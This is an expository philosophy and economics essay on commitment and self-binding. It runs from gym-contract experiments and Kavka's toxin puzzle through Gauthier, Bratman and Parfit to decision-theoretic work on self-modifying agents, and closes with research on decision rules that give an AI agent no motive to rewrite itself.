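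Economists have often taken people's willingness to bind themselves as a sign that they understand their own weakness. Ashraf and colleagues found some support for this when they asked people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one in a month, and then between the same two sums in six and seven months. Women who were impatient only in the first choice were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the locked account, though this estimate is again significant only at the 10% level. Among men the difference was small and could have been chance.

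Carrera, Royer and colleagues give reasons for doubt in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019). They asked 1,248 members of an American gym to choose between an unconditional $80 and $80 paid only if they visited at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer could not pay more and might pay nothing, so its only attraction was that it bound members to going. Even so, 49% chose it. The share was 64% when the threshold was eight visits and 32% when it was 16.

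The researchers then offered the same people $80 on condition that they visited *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% chose this over $80 with no conditions, although few people need help going to the gym less often. Those who accepted one kind of contract were also more likely to accept the other. Carrera and colleagues found no sign that people had confused the two contracts, and suggest that many misjudged what the offers were worth. The researchers also told some members how often those members had gone in the past, and that members tend to overestimate their future visits. This made them less willing to sign up to go more often. That is hard to explain if people sign because they know themselves well, but it fits John's view that self-aware people are wary of penalties.

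Members randomly assigned the 12-visit contract made about 3.5 more visits. Yet Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who chose the contracts lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 each on average, because many missed the threshold and others put off going and then crammed in visits at the end. The loss estimates depend on a model in which members gave later rewards a weight of 0.55 but believed the weight was 0.84. In that model, society as a whole gains slightly because someone else can use the forfeited money, but paying everyone a little per visit would have done much more good.

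Concern for appearances may add to the demand for commitment devices. Exley and Naecker (2017) report in *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices* that people want these devices more when others can observe their choice.

Defaults remain a concern in more recent work. In a trial of HIV testing in Malawi, published in 2025, Derksen and colleagues found that a substantial share of the people who put down deposits lost them. A 2019 review by Sheridan and colleagues pooled three weight-loss trials, with 409 participants in total, and found a short-term benefit of about 1.5 kg, with wide margins of error. The evidence for saving is stronger, but the average gain still comes from a minority who keep to their plans, and a person's willingness to sign a contract is a poor guide to whether it will help them.

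Some commitment devices work without a penalty. *Soft Commitments, Reminders, and Academic Performance* describes an experiment in which students could sign a non-binding agreement to stay on track for graduation. Those who received the offer were more likely to register for exams, take them and pass. Reminders alone made no difference, so the agreement seems to have been more than a reminder.

This matters because a suitable device is not always available. Andreou points out that people who sincerely want to stop procrastinating may procrastinate about finding one. If the traveller in the desert has no watch or bank card to hand over, he cannot bind himself by any of these outside means before the driver leaves.

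## Binding by intention alone

A traveller in the desert with nothing to hand over can still resolve to pay later. If that resolution guaranteed payment, he would need no watch, contract or penalty. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) isolated the question of whether a clear-headed person can bind himself this way, using an offer that rewards only an intention.

### A million dollars for an intention

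A billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner, which she trusts completely, will check whether she has the intention. The billionaire stresses that once she has been paid, she may change her mind about drinking the toxin and still keep the money.

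She would accept a day of illness for a million dollars. But she realises that by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking cannot change that. So she plans to form the intention to drink tonight and drop it tomorrow. This fails, because someone who plans to change her mind tomorrow does not intend to drink.

Outside incentives would solve the problem, but the billionaire's terms forbid them. She cannot sign a contract giving everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she does not drink, or hire a hitman to kill her in that case. The terms also rule out hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. She looks for evidence that earlier winners were the people who drank, and learns that nobody has had the offer before. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and mutters that she will drink the toxin.

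Kavka argues that she cannot form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. In his view, intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, and those reasons must lie in the act itself or its consequences. If intentions were instead commands to oneself, she could issue one at midnight and collect the money. She knows in advance that drinking will bring her only a day's illness. The money gives her a reason to *intend* to drink but no reason to drink, and only a reason to drink can support the intention. Kavka argues that evidence constrains belief in the same way. A large bribe to believe that the moon is made of cheese gives someone a motive to believe it but no evidence that it is true. *Reasons to Intend* calls such motives "state-given" reasons, because they come from the value of being in a state of mind.

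The puzzle still arises if the scanner is imperfect. Wapner (2024) cites estimates that real lie detectors are right 70% to 80% of the time. If a detector is right 75% of the time, both for people who intend to drink and for people who don't, a woman who sincerely intends to drink can expect $750,000, before subtracting anything for the illness, while one who only claims to intend it can expect $250,000.

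The traveller has the same difficulty, since he wants to intend to pay but foresees that he will have no reason to. The toxin case is a cleaner test in one respect, because nobody loses anything if the woman doesn't drink, so readers can't be swayed by a sense that she owes a rescuer. The cases also differ in that the billionaire rewards the intention itself, while the driver acts on a prediction of what the traveller will do. A woman who sincerely but wrongly expected to drink would therefore still be paid, but a naive traveller who made the same mistake about paying would not be rescued.

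Kavka's conclusion seems too strong, because people apparently form such intentions all the time. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, imagines offering someone thirty dollars now to mow his lawn for the next ten weeks while he is away. A rational person could sincerely agree and take the money, and few would call her irrational for then mowing the lawn. But she may also feel bound by her agreement with someone who is relying on her. The example therefore shows that people can sincerely agree to do unrewarding things later, but not that the intention alone gives them a reason to do them.

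### Predicting and deciding

Parfit held that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. But the woman who predicts that she won't drink could not solve her problem just by becoming more confident that she will, as Hieronymi (2026) explains in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper. People answer the question of whether they *will* do something with evidence, and the question of whether *to* do it with considerations for and against doing it. A tennis player might predict that she will lose because of her opponent's strengths, but she would decide to lose only if she saw some advantage in losing.

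In one of Hieronymi's examples, neuroscientists implant a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell him that at lunchtime they will make him decide to go for a walk. He believes them, so he is certain he will walk. To walk intentionally, he must still decide to, and he will do so because of something that seems to him to favour walking. His certainty neither replaces nor prevents that decision. Hieronymi argues that people can also be sure they will take a job before deciding to take it.

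So even if an oracle told the woman that she would drink, the prediction would not amount to an intention. She has no reason to drink, which is why she predicts that she will not. The traveller in the desert is in the same position. To help either of them, a theory must supply a reason that will still count when they have to act. If the traveller had such a reason, his confidence would be useful because, as Hieronymi points out, being sure that one's resolve will hold can be an important part of the reason for starting a difficult course.

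### McClennen on treating the plan as a whole

McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, looks for this reason in the plan as a whole. He objects to a principle he calls *separability*, which requires an agent partway through a plan to choose exactly as she would if she faced the remaining options with no history behind them. A man who had driven himself to town would refuse to give a stranger $1,000 for nothing. The rescued traveller has the same options, with the same results still to come, so separability requires him to refuse as well. It also requires the woman to treat the vial as if someone had just offered her a glass of poison.

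Separability is easy to confuse with the idea that consequences are what matter. McClennen accepts that idea, but thinks an agent can judge consequences over a whole course of action. An agent who accepts separability cannot cooperate with her future self, only predict what that self will do and adjust to it, as she would with a stranger. She may therefore have to rely on ropes and penalties, which use up resources, reduce her freedom and often work only in part. A resolute agent whose resolve others can recognise gets the same benefits without these drawbacks, and should do much better over a lifetime of promises and temptations.

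The difficulty is explaining why the later self should go along with the plan. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen answers that the later self has an incentive to keep the resolve when resolute choice gives the best result across the person's earlier and later selves. This is persuasive for someone who is saving for retirement and will need to trust her own plans again next month. It is much less persuasive for the traveller in town, who already has his benefit and will keep it whatever he does. He would have an ordinary, forward-looking reason to pay if breaking this plan made his later plans less reliable, but the puzzle assumes that it has no such effect.

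Without them, McClennen's comparison shows that resolute agents do better. It shows that paying the driver is rational only if the success of a way of choosing determines whether the resulting choices are rational. Causal decision theorists reject that assumption in Newcomb's problem too. In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, Mele (1996) criticises McClennen's and David Gauthier's accounts of how rationally forming an intention relates to rationally acting on it.

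### Gauthier's test for keeping a plan

Gauthier, best known for trying to derive morality from rational self-interest through "constrained maximization", agrees with Kavka that it is rational to intend an act only if one can expect that doing it will be rational. MacIntosh (2022) lists this among Gauthier's principles. Kavka argues that because drinking is irrational, the woman cannot rationally intend to drink. Gauthier thinks a satisfactory theory should let her form such a valuable intention, so he concludes that drinking must be rational.

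*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) begins with a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better harvesting together, but the farmer is about to retire to Florida and doesn't care about his neighbour, so once he has had help he will gain nothing by returning it. He is also a poor liar, and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. The case has the same structure as the one in the desert. If the farmer cannot sincerely promise to return the help, he will harvest alone.

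Gauthier argues that the farmer's reason for keeping his promise has to remain the stronger one when the time comes to help. Suppose instead that the value of the whole arrangement counted most when he promised, but the cost of helping rightly counted most a week later. The farmer would know this when he promised, so he couldn't sincerely say that he would help.

A commitment cannot always outweigh an agent's other reasons, however. Gauthier considers a man who promises to meet someone tomorrow no matter what, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He should break that promise. Another man offers $100 for an object that he should have known the owner would sell for $50. His offer was a mistake, but he should still pay, because nobody would deal with a buyer who backed out whenever he decided that he had offered too much. Gauthier therefore proposes that,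 when the time comes to act, an agent should keep a commitment if doing so leaves her at least as well off as she would have expected to be had she made no commitment. Otherwise she should do whatever is now best.

| Commitment | If the agent keeps it | If the agent had made none | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the driver | Alive, $1,000 poorer | Left in the desert | Keep |
| Drink the toxin | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | No money, no illness | Keep |
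| Pay $100 for an object worth more than that to the buyer | Has the object | Does not have it | Keep |
| Meet someone instead of preparing for an interview | Unprepared | Prepared | Break |
| Stop maintaining a shared lane if the neighbour stops | No usable lane | Maintains the lane alone | Break |

The last row shows a threat that has failed. The farmer would rather maintain the lane alone than have no lane, so carrying out the threat would leave him worse off than if he had never made it. He knows this beforehand, so he cannot sincerely make the threat. A promise and a threat can therefore look equally useful at the outset even though the agent can sincerely make only the promise.

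Gauthier defends drinking the toxin by supposing that the woman could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to pour the toxin into her mouth in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of her intention, it would be worth doing for a million dollars. Deciding to drink would get her the same money without the bad night, so it must be better. A critic can accept this and still say that drinking is irrational. The straps would work because they leave her no choice when the toxin arrives, but if she had only decided to drink, she could still put the glass down. Gauthier answers that, on the critic's view, a rational person has to get around her own rationality to get what she wants, and that we should prefer an account that avoids this result, if there is one.

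Gauthier's own account does not avoid it altogether. Suppose the farmer will get 5 if he harvests alone. If the neighbours help each other, he has an 80% chance of 8 and a 20% chance of 0, and he will learn which before he has to return the help. A promise to help whatever happens is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to him, so he would like to make it. But if he is unlucky, keeping it would leave him with 0 when he could have had 5, and by Gauthier's test he should break it. He can sincerely promise only to help if he is lucky. That promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the neighbour, who refuses because he gets 9 by harvesting alone.

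In earlier papers, Gauthier had held that an agent should keep even a promise that turned out badly, because it was a good bet when she made it. Theories that choose policies by the agent's prior beliefs later took the same view. Gauthier had abandoned this view by 1994, arguing that such an agent directly disregards what she has since learned. Under his revised test, an agent keeps to a plan only while the evidence shows that it has served her.

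Gauthier softens the result by allowing agents to adopt general policies. If a firm does better by always retaliating against price cuts than by having no such policy, it should retaliate even when a particular act of retaliation costs more than it gains. He still excludes threats so disastrous to carry out that the loss would outweigh everything the policy had gained. This makes the account more realistic but harder to apply, because carrying out a failed threat is irrational if the agent made it in isolation but may be rational if it was part of a policy. An agent who regrets a commitment can ask how broad a policy she adopted, and she may not know the answer.

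### Regret at the end of the plan

Michael Bratman uses a different test. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), a person should stick to a resolution if she would be glad at the end of the plan that she had stuck to it, and would regret it if she had not. Suppose that someone at a party has resolved to stop after one glass of wine, and the host offers a second. She would rather accept, but she expects to be pleased tomorrow if she refuses and sorry if she does not, so she should refuse. Neither her present preference nor the mere fact that she made a plan settles the matter. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, explains that Bratman wanted to avoid both extremes because he thought that a purely resolute agent could not respond to a new assessment of her options, and that a purely sophisticated one could not explain why people should sometimes resist temptation.

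By this test the woman should not drink the toxin, since drinking it would make her ill for nothing and she would not regret keeping the million dollars without drinking. She can foresee this at midnight, so she does not get the money. Gauthier notes that he and Bratman disagree about the puzzle. The selfish traveller has the same problem, because once he is safely home with his $1,000, he will not wish he had given it away. Bratman's condition therefore helps people whose preferences shift temporarily, as with the wine, but not people whose plans stop being useful once they have succeeded.

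It also has trouble with some cases of temptation. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) discusses Warren Quinn's puzzle about a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he may permanently turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but after 1,000 steps he would give back all $10,000,000 to be rid of the pain. He ought to choose a stopping point, and Bratman argues that he should then keep to it, because it is his best protection against ending up in agony and he can expect to regret abandoning it. White objects that this does not explain why a man who never made a plan and turns the dial all the way up has clearly gone wrong too. White proposes to judge him by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt, whether or not he adopted one.

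Quinn's own rule is stricter than Bratman's because it keeps a reasonable strategy binding if that strategy correctly anticipated all the facts. The traveller knew in the desert exactly what his situation would be at the cash machine, so under Quinn's rule he would have to pay.

Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, suggests that the relevant regret is about trust. The person looking back asks how she could have trusted that intention, and she can ask this even when things turned out well.

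### Leaving the question closed

The philosopher Richard Holton argues that an agent may rationally decline to reconsider her plan when the time comes to act. He understands a resolution as an intention formed partly to withstand expected temptations. Temptation often affects judgement as well as desire, so a smoker trying to quit comes to believe, with a cigarette in front of her, that one more will do no harm. If she reconsiders her resolution then, she will judge badly. A habit of not reconsidering resolutions may therefore serve her better than thinking afresh each time.

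Hinchman (2017) criticises both Holton and Bratman in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, and states the difficulty with any such view. Forming an intention is supposed to make it rational for a person to follow through even if she would abandon the intention if she reconsidered. But what is rational for her seems to depend on how things look to her when she acts. Hinchman answers that people who commit themselves expect to be "swept along" by a story they are taking part in.

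Holton's argument works best for the smoker, whose earlier judgement was probably better. The traveller in town is as clear-headed as he was in the desert, and thinking the matter over takes him little effort, so the usual reasons for not reconsidering do not apply. A habit of never reconsidering promises would still have got him the ride, and if he truly had it, he might pay without thinking about it. But Arbital's driver asks follow-up questions, and a man who can keep his resolution only by not thinking about it would have to think about it to answer them. The woman with the toxin has the same problem, because before midnight she works out the case against drinking while still trying to form the intention that she would later have to leave unexamined.

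### The charge of plan worship

All of these defences face the objection that a plan is only a means to an end. Once the traveller is in town and the million is in the bank, the end has been achieved, and continuing with the plan can only do harm. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to follow a useful rule even when breaking it would plainly be better, and paying the driver looks like plan worship. *On the Rationalist* argues that those who favour drinking the toxin must show that their reason for keeping the plan is stronger, all things considered, than the reasons against it. The illness is a clear reason against drinking, and only a fact about the past counts in favour.

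Bratman limits his own view to avoid the charge of rule worship. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he defends habits of not reconsidering plans because people have limited time for thought and need to coordinate. He uses the value of these habits to justify only cases in which someone carries on without deliberating, so the habits cannot help a traveller who is already at the cash machine wondering what to do.

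McClennen would deny that the plan is merely a means. He borrows John Rawls's distinction between maxims and practices. A maxim sums up what has usually worked, so anyone may set it aside when following it would not work. A practice, such as keeping agreements, exists only if those who take part give up the right to decide each case on its merits. If the traveller's resolution is a maxim, he should drop it once he is in town. But a maxim would never have persuaded the driver, so the traveller needs to treat his resolution as a practice. This explains what he must be like to get the ride, but it doesn't answer the critic, who agrees that the traveller should want to be like that and still sees no reason for him to pay.

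Andreou offers a way around part of this deadlock. The earlier objection to resolute choice was that someone who chooses to pay must, in some sense, prefer to pay. She replies that preferences are comparative judgements, which a choice may fail to follow, so an agent can intelligibly carry out a plan despite now preferring not to. She also argues that a good way of deliberating seems to conflict with a bad act only because the two are judged by different standards. Accepting the ride and paying is good when judged as a whole course, as is the deliberation that produces it, but both bring a loss when judged moment by moment. The verdicts on the act and the deliberation agree if the critic uses the same standard for both. This removes the paradox of a rational procedure that recommends irrational acts, but the agent still has to decide which standard to use, and Kavka and Gauthier disagree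 about that.

Andreou also concludes that if rational agents can be resolute, binding themselves with ropes or penalties may be needlessly roundabout. Such devices might be needed only when agents are irrationally irresolute.

Hieronymi's distinction helps show what the critic must accept in return. She describes people who expect to decide badly as "planning around" their own future choices, as if someone else were going to make them. She regards this as a defect of agency, a familiar kind of weakness of will. The sophisticated traveller plans around himself when he looks for a watch to leave with the driver. But Hieronymi's examples are people who will fail to do what they have most reason to do, such as a professor who agrees to write a book review he will never finish. The traveller is like the professor only if he has most reason to pay when he reaches town. If he does not, he will be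 choosing well at each moment, and planning around himself will not be weakness.

Intention alone can therefore bind an agent who already regards a successful plan as a sufficient reason to carry it out. A traveller with this view can decide to pay, expect to pay, and let the driver see both. A traveller who accepts the charge of plan worship cannot do this just because it would save his life, since the benefit of holding a different view of reasons is not evidence that the view is true. He would have to change what he is disposed to do instead.

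## Changing one's own dispositions or decision rule

Parfit (1984) describes a drug that can change what someone is disposed to do within seconds, in a story he calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", after Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict*. A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber orders the man to open the safe where he keeps his gold, and threatens to start shooting his children, one by one, unless he gets the gold within five minutes. Both handing over the gold and refusing look like mistakes. If the man hands it over, the robber still has a reason to kill the whole family, because they could describe the getaway car. If the man refuses, the robber may well shoot one child to show that he is serious.

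The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks some before the robber can stop him. Soon he is reeling around the room, saying that he loves his children, so he would like the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says it is agony and asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only run, and he has less reason to kill a man who is too irrational to write down the getaway car's number. The man may hurt himself or his children before the police arrive, but he has no gun, so this risk is small compared with the one he has escaped.

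It matters that the robber can see the drug's effect. A sane man who had firmly decided never to open the safe would be just as unlikely to open it, but the robber could not see that he had decided this and might shoot a child to find out.

Parfit thinks any plausible theory of rationality would approve of taking the drug, but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality". The case is a counterexample to the claim that acting on a motive cannot be irrational if it is rational to give oneself that motive and would be irrational to get rid of it. The man would be foolish to swallow an antidote while the robber is in the house, but this does not make it sensible to ask for more torture.

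The drugged man may seem a poor guide to the traveller in the desert, because he cannot think straight and the traveller is lucid when he reaches the cash machine. Parfit's other example is Kate, a lucid writer whose strongest desire is that her books should be as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed. She regards this overwork as irrational, because she believes that only happiness makes her life go better and that it is irrational to do what makes her own life worse. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and she would be less happy overall. Kate can therefore say that some of her acts are irrational but that she is not, because she has the motives that are best for her. Parfit concedes that if she could stop working on a particular evening by an effort of will, she is irrational in a very weak sense. A traveller who made himself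 trustworthy and then paid the driver would be in Kate's position.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

In his early work, including *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier rejects this split between a rational disposition and the irrational acts it leads to. According to Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Gauthier's view is that a disposition is rational if having it can be expected to be best for the agent, and an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. So if it is rational to become trustworthy, it is rational to keep one's promises even when breaking them would be to one's advantage.

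Gauthier calls the disposition he recommends *constrained maximization*. A "straightforward maximizer" always does whatever is best for himself at the time, while a "constrained maximizer" keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people he expects to keep them too. Constrained maximizers benefit because others will make agreements with them. Someone who seemed trustworthy but cheated would do better still, so Gauthier supposes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often tell which disposition they have.

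How often is often enough? Suppose that people meet in pairs. Compared with making no agreement, each gains g if both keep one. Someone who cheats a constrained maximizer gains t, and his victim loses l. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, p the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that one of them trusts a straightforward maximizer and is cheated. The expected gains per meeting are

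constrained: rpg − (1 − r)ql

straightforward: rqt.

Constrained maximization does better when the first expression is larger than the second, which rearranges to

p/q > t/g + (1 − r)l / (rg).

When g is 3, t is 6 and l is 3, the condition simplifies to p/q > 1 + 1/r. If constrained maximizers recognise each other 80% of the time and are cheated in 20% of their meetings with straightforward maximizers, p/q is 4. Constrained maximizers then do better than straightforward ones if they make up more than a third of the population.

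| Share who are constrained | Constrained maximizer gains | Straightforward maximizer gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1/2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 9/10 | 2.10 | 1.08 |

With these payoffs, p must be more than twice q even if nearly everyone is constrained. Someone who became the only constrained maximizer in a large population would lose about 0.6 per meeting and gain nothing, so the case for adopting this disposition depends heavily on how many others already have it.

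The calculation doesn't specify what people must be able to detect in each other. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, notes that Parfit's traveller reveals his beliefs, whereas Gauthier's bargainers can see each other's dispositions. In a similar case by John Broome, a shepherd wants to trade his juiciest lamb for his flock's safe passage, and the wolf can read his intentions. Greene argues that beliefs, dispositions and intentions matter only as clues to what someone will do. A driver who expects the traveller to change his mind will leave him behind, even if the traveller is sincere.

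The person making the prediction can even be oneself. In another of Greene's examples, a reluctant runner offers himself a deal to run three laps of the park instead of his usual four. The offer gets him out of the house only if he believes it. If he can foresee that after three laps he will judge a fourth worth running, he stays home and gets no exercise.

### The bomb and the coconut

Even if constrained maximization benefits the agent, Gauthier must still show that the acts it leads to are rational. Parfit challenges this step with a story about two people on a desert island who can each tell how the other is disposed to act. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. This is reasonable because the bomber can see that threatening him is now pointless. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber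 threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

Gauthier originally held that it is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it for good reasons. This implies that the man should refuse and die, which Gauthier at first accepted. He later required that the person still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better, much like the test he applied to single commitments in *Assure and Threaten*. Under this revised view, the man may hand over the coconut, because his disposition has turned out badly.

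In Parfit's next version of the story, the man would have died some time ago if he had not learned to ignore threats. His disposition has made his life go better overall, even if it kills him today, so Gauthier's revised view again requires him to refuse. Giving in would not condemn him to slavery, because a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Parfit can see the appeal of staying loyal to a disposition that makes one keep promises, but he sees no appeal in dying for a coconut because ignoring threats was once a good idea.

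Gauthier could weaken his view further and hold that it is rational to act on a disposition only while *having* it is still good for the agent. This gives the right answer about the coconut, but it undermines his defence of promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they are negotiating. Once the other side has done its part, someone who could break his promise quickly and secretly would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it.

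| Acting on a disposition is rational if | Coconut | Coconut, if the disposition once saved his life | Promise he could secretly break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring it seemed best at the time | Refuse and die | Refuse and die | Keep |
| Acquiring it still seems to have made his life better | Hand it over | Refuse and die | Keep |
| Having it is still good for him | Hand it over | Hand it over | Break |

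Greene's point about prediction supports Gauthier a little. If the other side predicts conduct, it will not bargain with someone who would stop being trustworthy once the bargain is made, so a temporary disposition is useful only against people who judge by one's present state of mind alone. It can therefore be valuable to be someone who will keep the promise. Parfit accepts this and denies only that keeping the promise must then be rational.

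Parfit argues that the man on the island cannot excuse himself by saying that he is now disposed to ignore threats and cannot help it. If only a man's own desires and dispositions stand in his way, he could have acted otherwise in the sense that matters for judging him. The strength of his disposition might spare him some criticism, but it would not make it rational for him to ignore a threat and die.

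### What the dispute is about

Gauthier also replied to the story of the robber, arguing that the victim's crazy behaviour benefits him by convincing the robber that threats are useless, so it is rational on anyone's theory. Parfit therefore changes the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The behaviour now has only bad effects. The man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beats his children because he loves them. On Gauthier's view even this is rational, because it results from an advantageous state of mind. Gauthier suggested that "rational" is a technical term here. Parfit answers that this would make the view trivial, when Gauthier meant it to correct our ordinary ideas about rationality.

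Gauthier also argued that people do better if they accept his view than if they accept the Self-interest Theory. But under the Self-interest Theory, people should already acquire useful dispositions where they can. The traveller should become a payer on both theories, which differ only on whether he acts rationally when he pays. Gauthier therefore also has to claim that people cannot become disposed to do what they consider irrational. He makes this claim about nuclear deterrence, arguing that a government that thought retaliation irrational could not sincerely intend to retaliate. Parfit thinks this may often be true, though the man with the drug is an exception. Where it is true, it would be useful to believe that acts like paying and retaliating are rational.

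A useful belief can still be false. Gauthier originally argued from the Self-interest Theory, claiming that it recommends believing his own theory instead. Shelly Kagan pointed out that this cannot work. The two theories contradict each other, so Gauthier's is false if the Self-interest Theory is true, and if the Self-interest Theory is false, it does not matter what it recommends believing. Gauthier also imagined a demon who rewards people for holding false beliefs about rationality. In Parfit's version, the demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie.

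Gauthier's other main argument was that someone who accepts a policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. David Lewis had denied this in the case of deterrence, maintaining that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Parfit sides with Lewis, arguing that a country's intention to retaliate protects it and the traveller's disposition to pay gets him his ride, while retaliating and paying are unwelcome side effects.

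Parfit's examples seem decisive against the general principle that an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition. They are less troubling for someone who thinks paying the driver is rational on other grounds. "Side effect" is also an awkward description of the payment if the driver predicts conduct, since nobody can have the disposition she rewards and reliably fail to pay. But the dispute makes very little practical difference to a person who can change his disposition, because either philosopher would advise him to become a payer.

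### Rules that judge themselves

The same issue arises for an agent that can replace its entire decision rule. In 1982, Brian Skyrms observed that choosing a decision rule is itself a decision problem, so an agent can use a rule to decide which rule to adopt. Meacham turns this into a precise test using "comprehensive strategies", each of which assigns an act to every decision problem, where a problem consists of the agent's probabilities, its values and the acts available to it. A decision rule is *self-recommending*, relative to a given set of probabilities and values, if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those the rule ranks best given those probabilities and values.

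Meacham does not expect a good rule to pass in every situation. He allows for three kinds of agent:

- Someone knows that a coin landed heads but will have forgotten by the time she can bet on it. She would now prefer a strategy of betting on heads regardless.
- Someone cares about everyone's happiness but expects to care only about money later. She would now prefer a strategy that keeps promoting happiness.
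- An alcoholic would enjoy an evening at the bar without drinking, but believes that she would drink if she went. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, yet the rule sensibly advises her to stay at home.

In these cases the problem comes from bad information, changed values or a failure to follow the rule. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update by conditionalization, keep the same values, and almost certainly follow their decision rule.

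Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) still fail. For EDT, Meacham uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The agent sees whether the million is there before it chooses, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents, and an EDT agent takes both boxes whatever it sees. The predictor foresees this, so the agent usually finds only the $1,000. An agent that took just the million-dollar box, full or empty, would usually find it full, and before the agent sees the boxes, EDT ranks that way of choosing above its own. CDT fails in Satan's Apple, where agents who follow it take every piece and lose Eden. CDT ranks a rule of stopping after a hundred pieces far above taking them all.

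Meacham counts this as some reason to look for a better rule. Parfit's argument suggests that it is less worrying, since he thinks an acceptable theory can recommend making oneself irrational. The example of the demon with the bow tie also shows that the test can be unfair, because any rule would recommend its own replacement if someone offered a large enough reward for holding a different belief. Failing the test looks more like a defect when the rewards depend only on what the agent does, because an agent following another rule then earns more just by choosing differently.

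### What a causal decision theorist would turn into

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself at noon and expects to meet several Newcomb predictors later, each right 99% of the time. One of them will examine the agent that evening. Becoming a one-boxer at noon will probably *cause* the evening predictor to put the million in the box, so CDT recommends the change.

Another predictor examined the agent this morning and has already filled the box or left it empty. Nothing the agent does at noon can change that. According to CDT, a successor that took one box from the morning predictor would only give up $1,000. So the agent rewrites itself to take one box when the prediction depends on what the agent was like after noon, and both boxes otherwise. Decision theorists call the resulting rule "son of CDT".

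The case for self-modification depends on whether the agent can causally influence the prediction, regardless of when it is announced. If a predictor makes up her mind tomorrow using only a scan she took this morning, the agent can no longer influence her prediction. Similarly, a CDT traveller who gained the power to rewrite himself only after reaching town would make himself pay future drivers, but not the one who had just driven him there.

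The successor is strange because it treats the two Newcomb problems differently even though the boxes, the sums and the predictor's accuracy are the same. A defender of CDT can say that this is correct, since the agent could influence only one of the predictions. Critics will point out that followers of the rule predictably get $1,000 from the morning predictor and $1,000,000 from the evening one. Greene finds a similar dependence on timing in Gauthier's principle, which he restates as requiring an act if it belonged to the plan that was best at some earlier time. Gauthier doesn't specify that time, but the traveller should pay if it falls before the driver judges him and should not pay if it falls afterwards.

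A prediction can also come too early for self-modification to help. Meacham imagines a predictor who makes her prediction before the agent is born. However early the agent binds itself, it cannot influence her prediction, so according to CDT it should take both boxes, and it will probably get only $1,000. The complaint that CDT's followers end up poor therefore still applies to agents who can bind themselves. The agent's designer may be able to influence the prediction. If the predictor bases it on the finished design, a designer who follows CDT has good reason to build a one-boxer.

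EDT has a different limit. An EDT agent that expects to face the transparent boxes can bind itself to taking only one, as long as it does so before looking. It would do this even if the predictor had acted before it was born, because binding itself would be evidence of a favorable prediction. Once it has seen the boxes, it already knows what they contain, so binding itself no longer provides that evidence.

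### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for decision rules that an agent using them would not want to replace. Their interest comes from AI safety, where giving an AI system a desirable property does little good if the system will later be motivated to remove it. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, so that they repeat over time as tiles repeat across a floor. They count it as a kind of inconsistency when a decision theory recommends switching to another, and note that CDT does so in Newcomb's problem. This holds only for predictions that have not yet been made, since CDT ranks taking both boxes highest once the prediction is fixed.

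Their results concern two versions of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). Both calculate expected value from the agent's prior. UDT 1.1, the later version, chooses the best complete policy. UDT 1.0, the original, chooses the best response to each observation separately, so the agent's choices can be badly coordinated. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button. An experimenter then erases its memory of the press and tells it that this is the second round, and it presses again. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixture earns nothing. If the agent's prior makes it likely that the other press is red, UDT 1.0 presses red, whereas UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and chooses green both times.

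Demski and colleagues need only one assumption, *fairness*, to show that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. Fairness means that a policy's value depends only on the outward behaviour it leads to once any self-modifications have taken effect. For any policy that includes rewriting oneself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting. For example, a robot could pretend to alter its circuits with a soldering iron and then act just as the altered robot would have acted. By fairness, the two policies are equally good.

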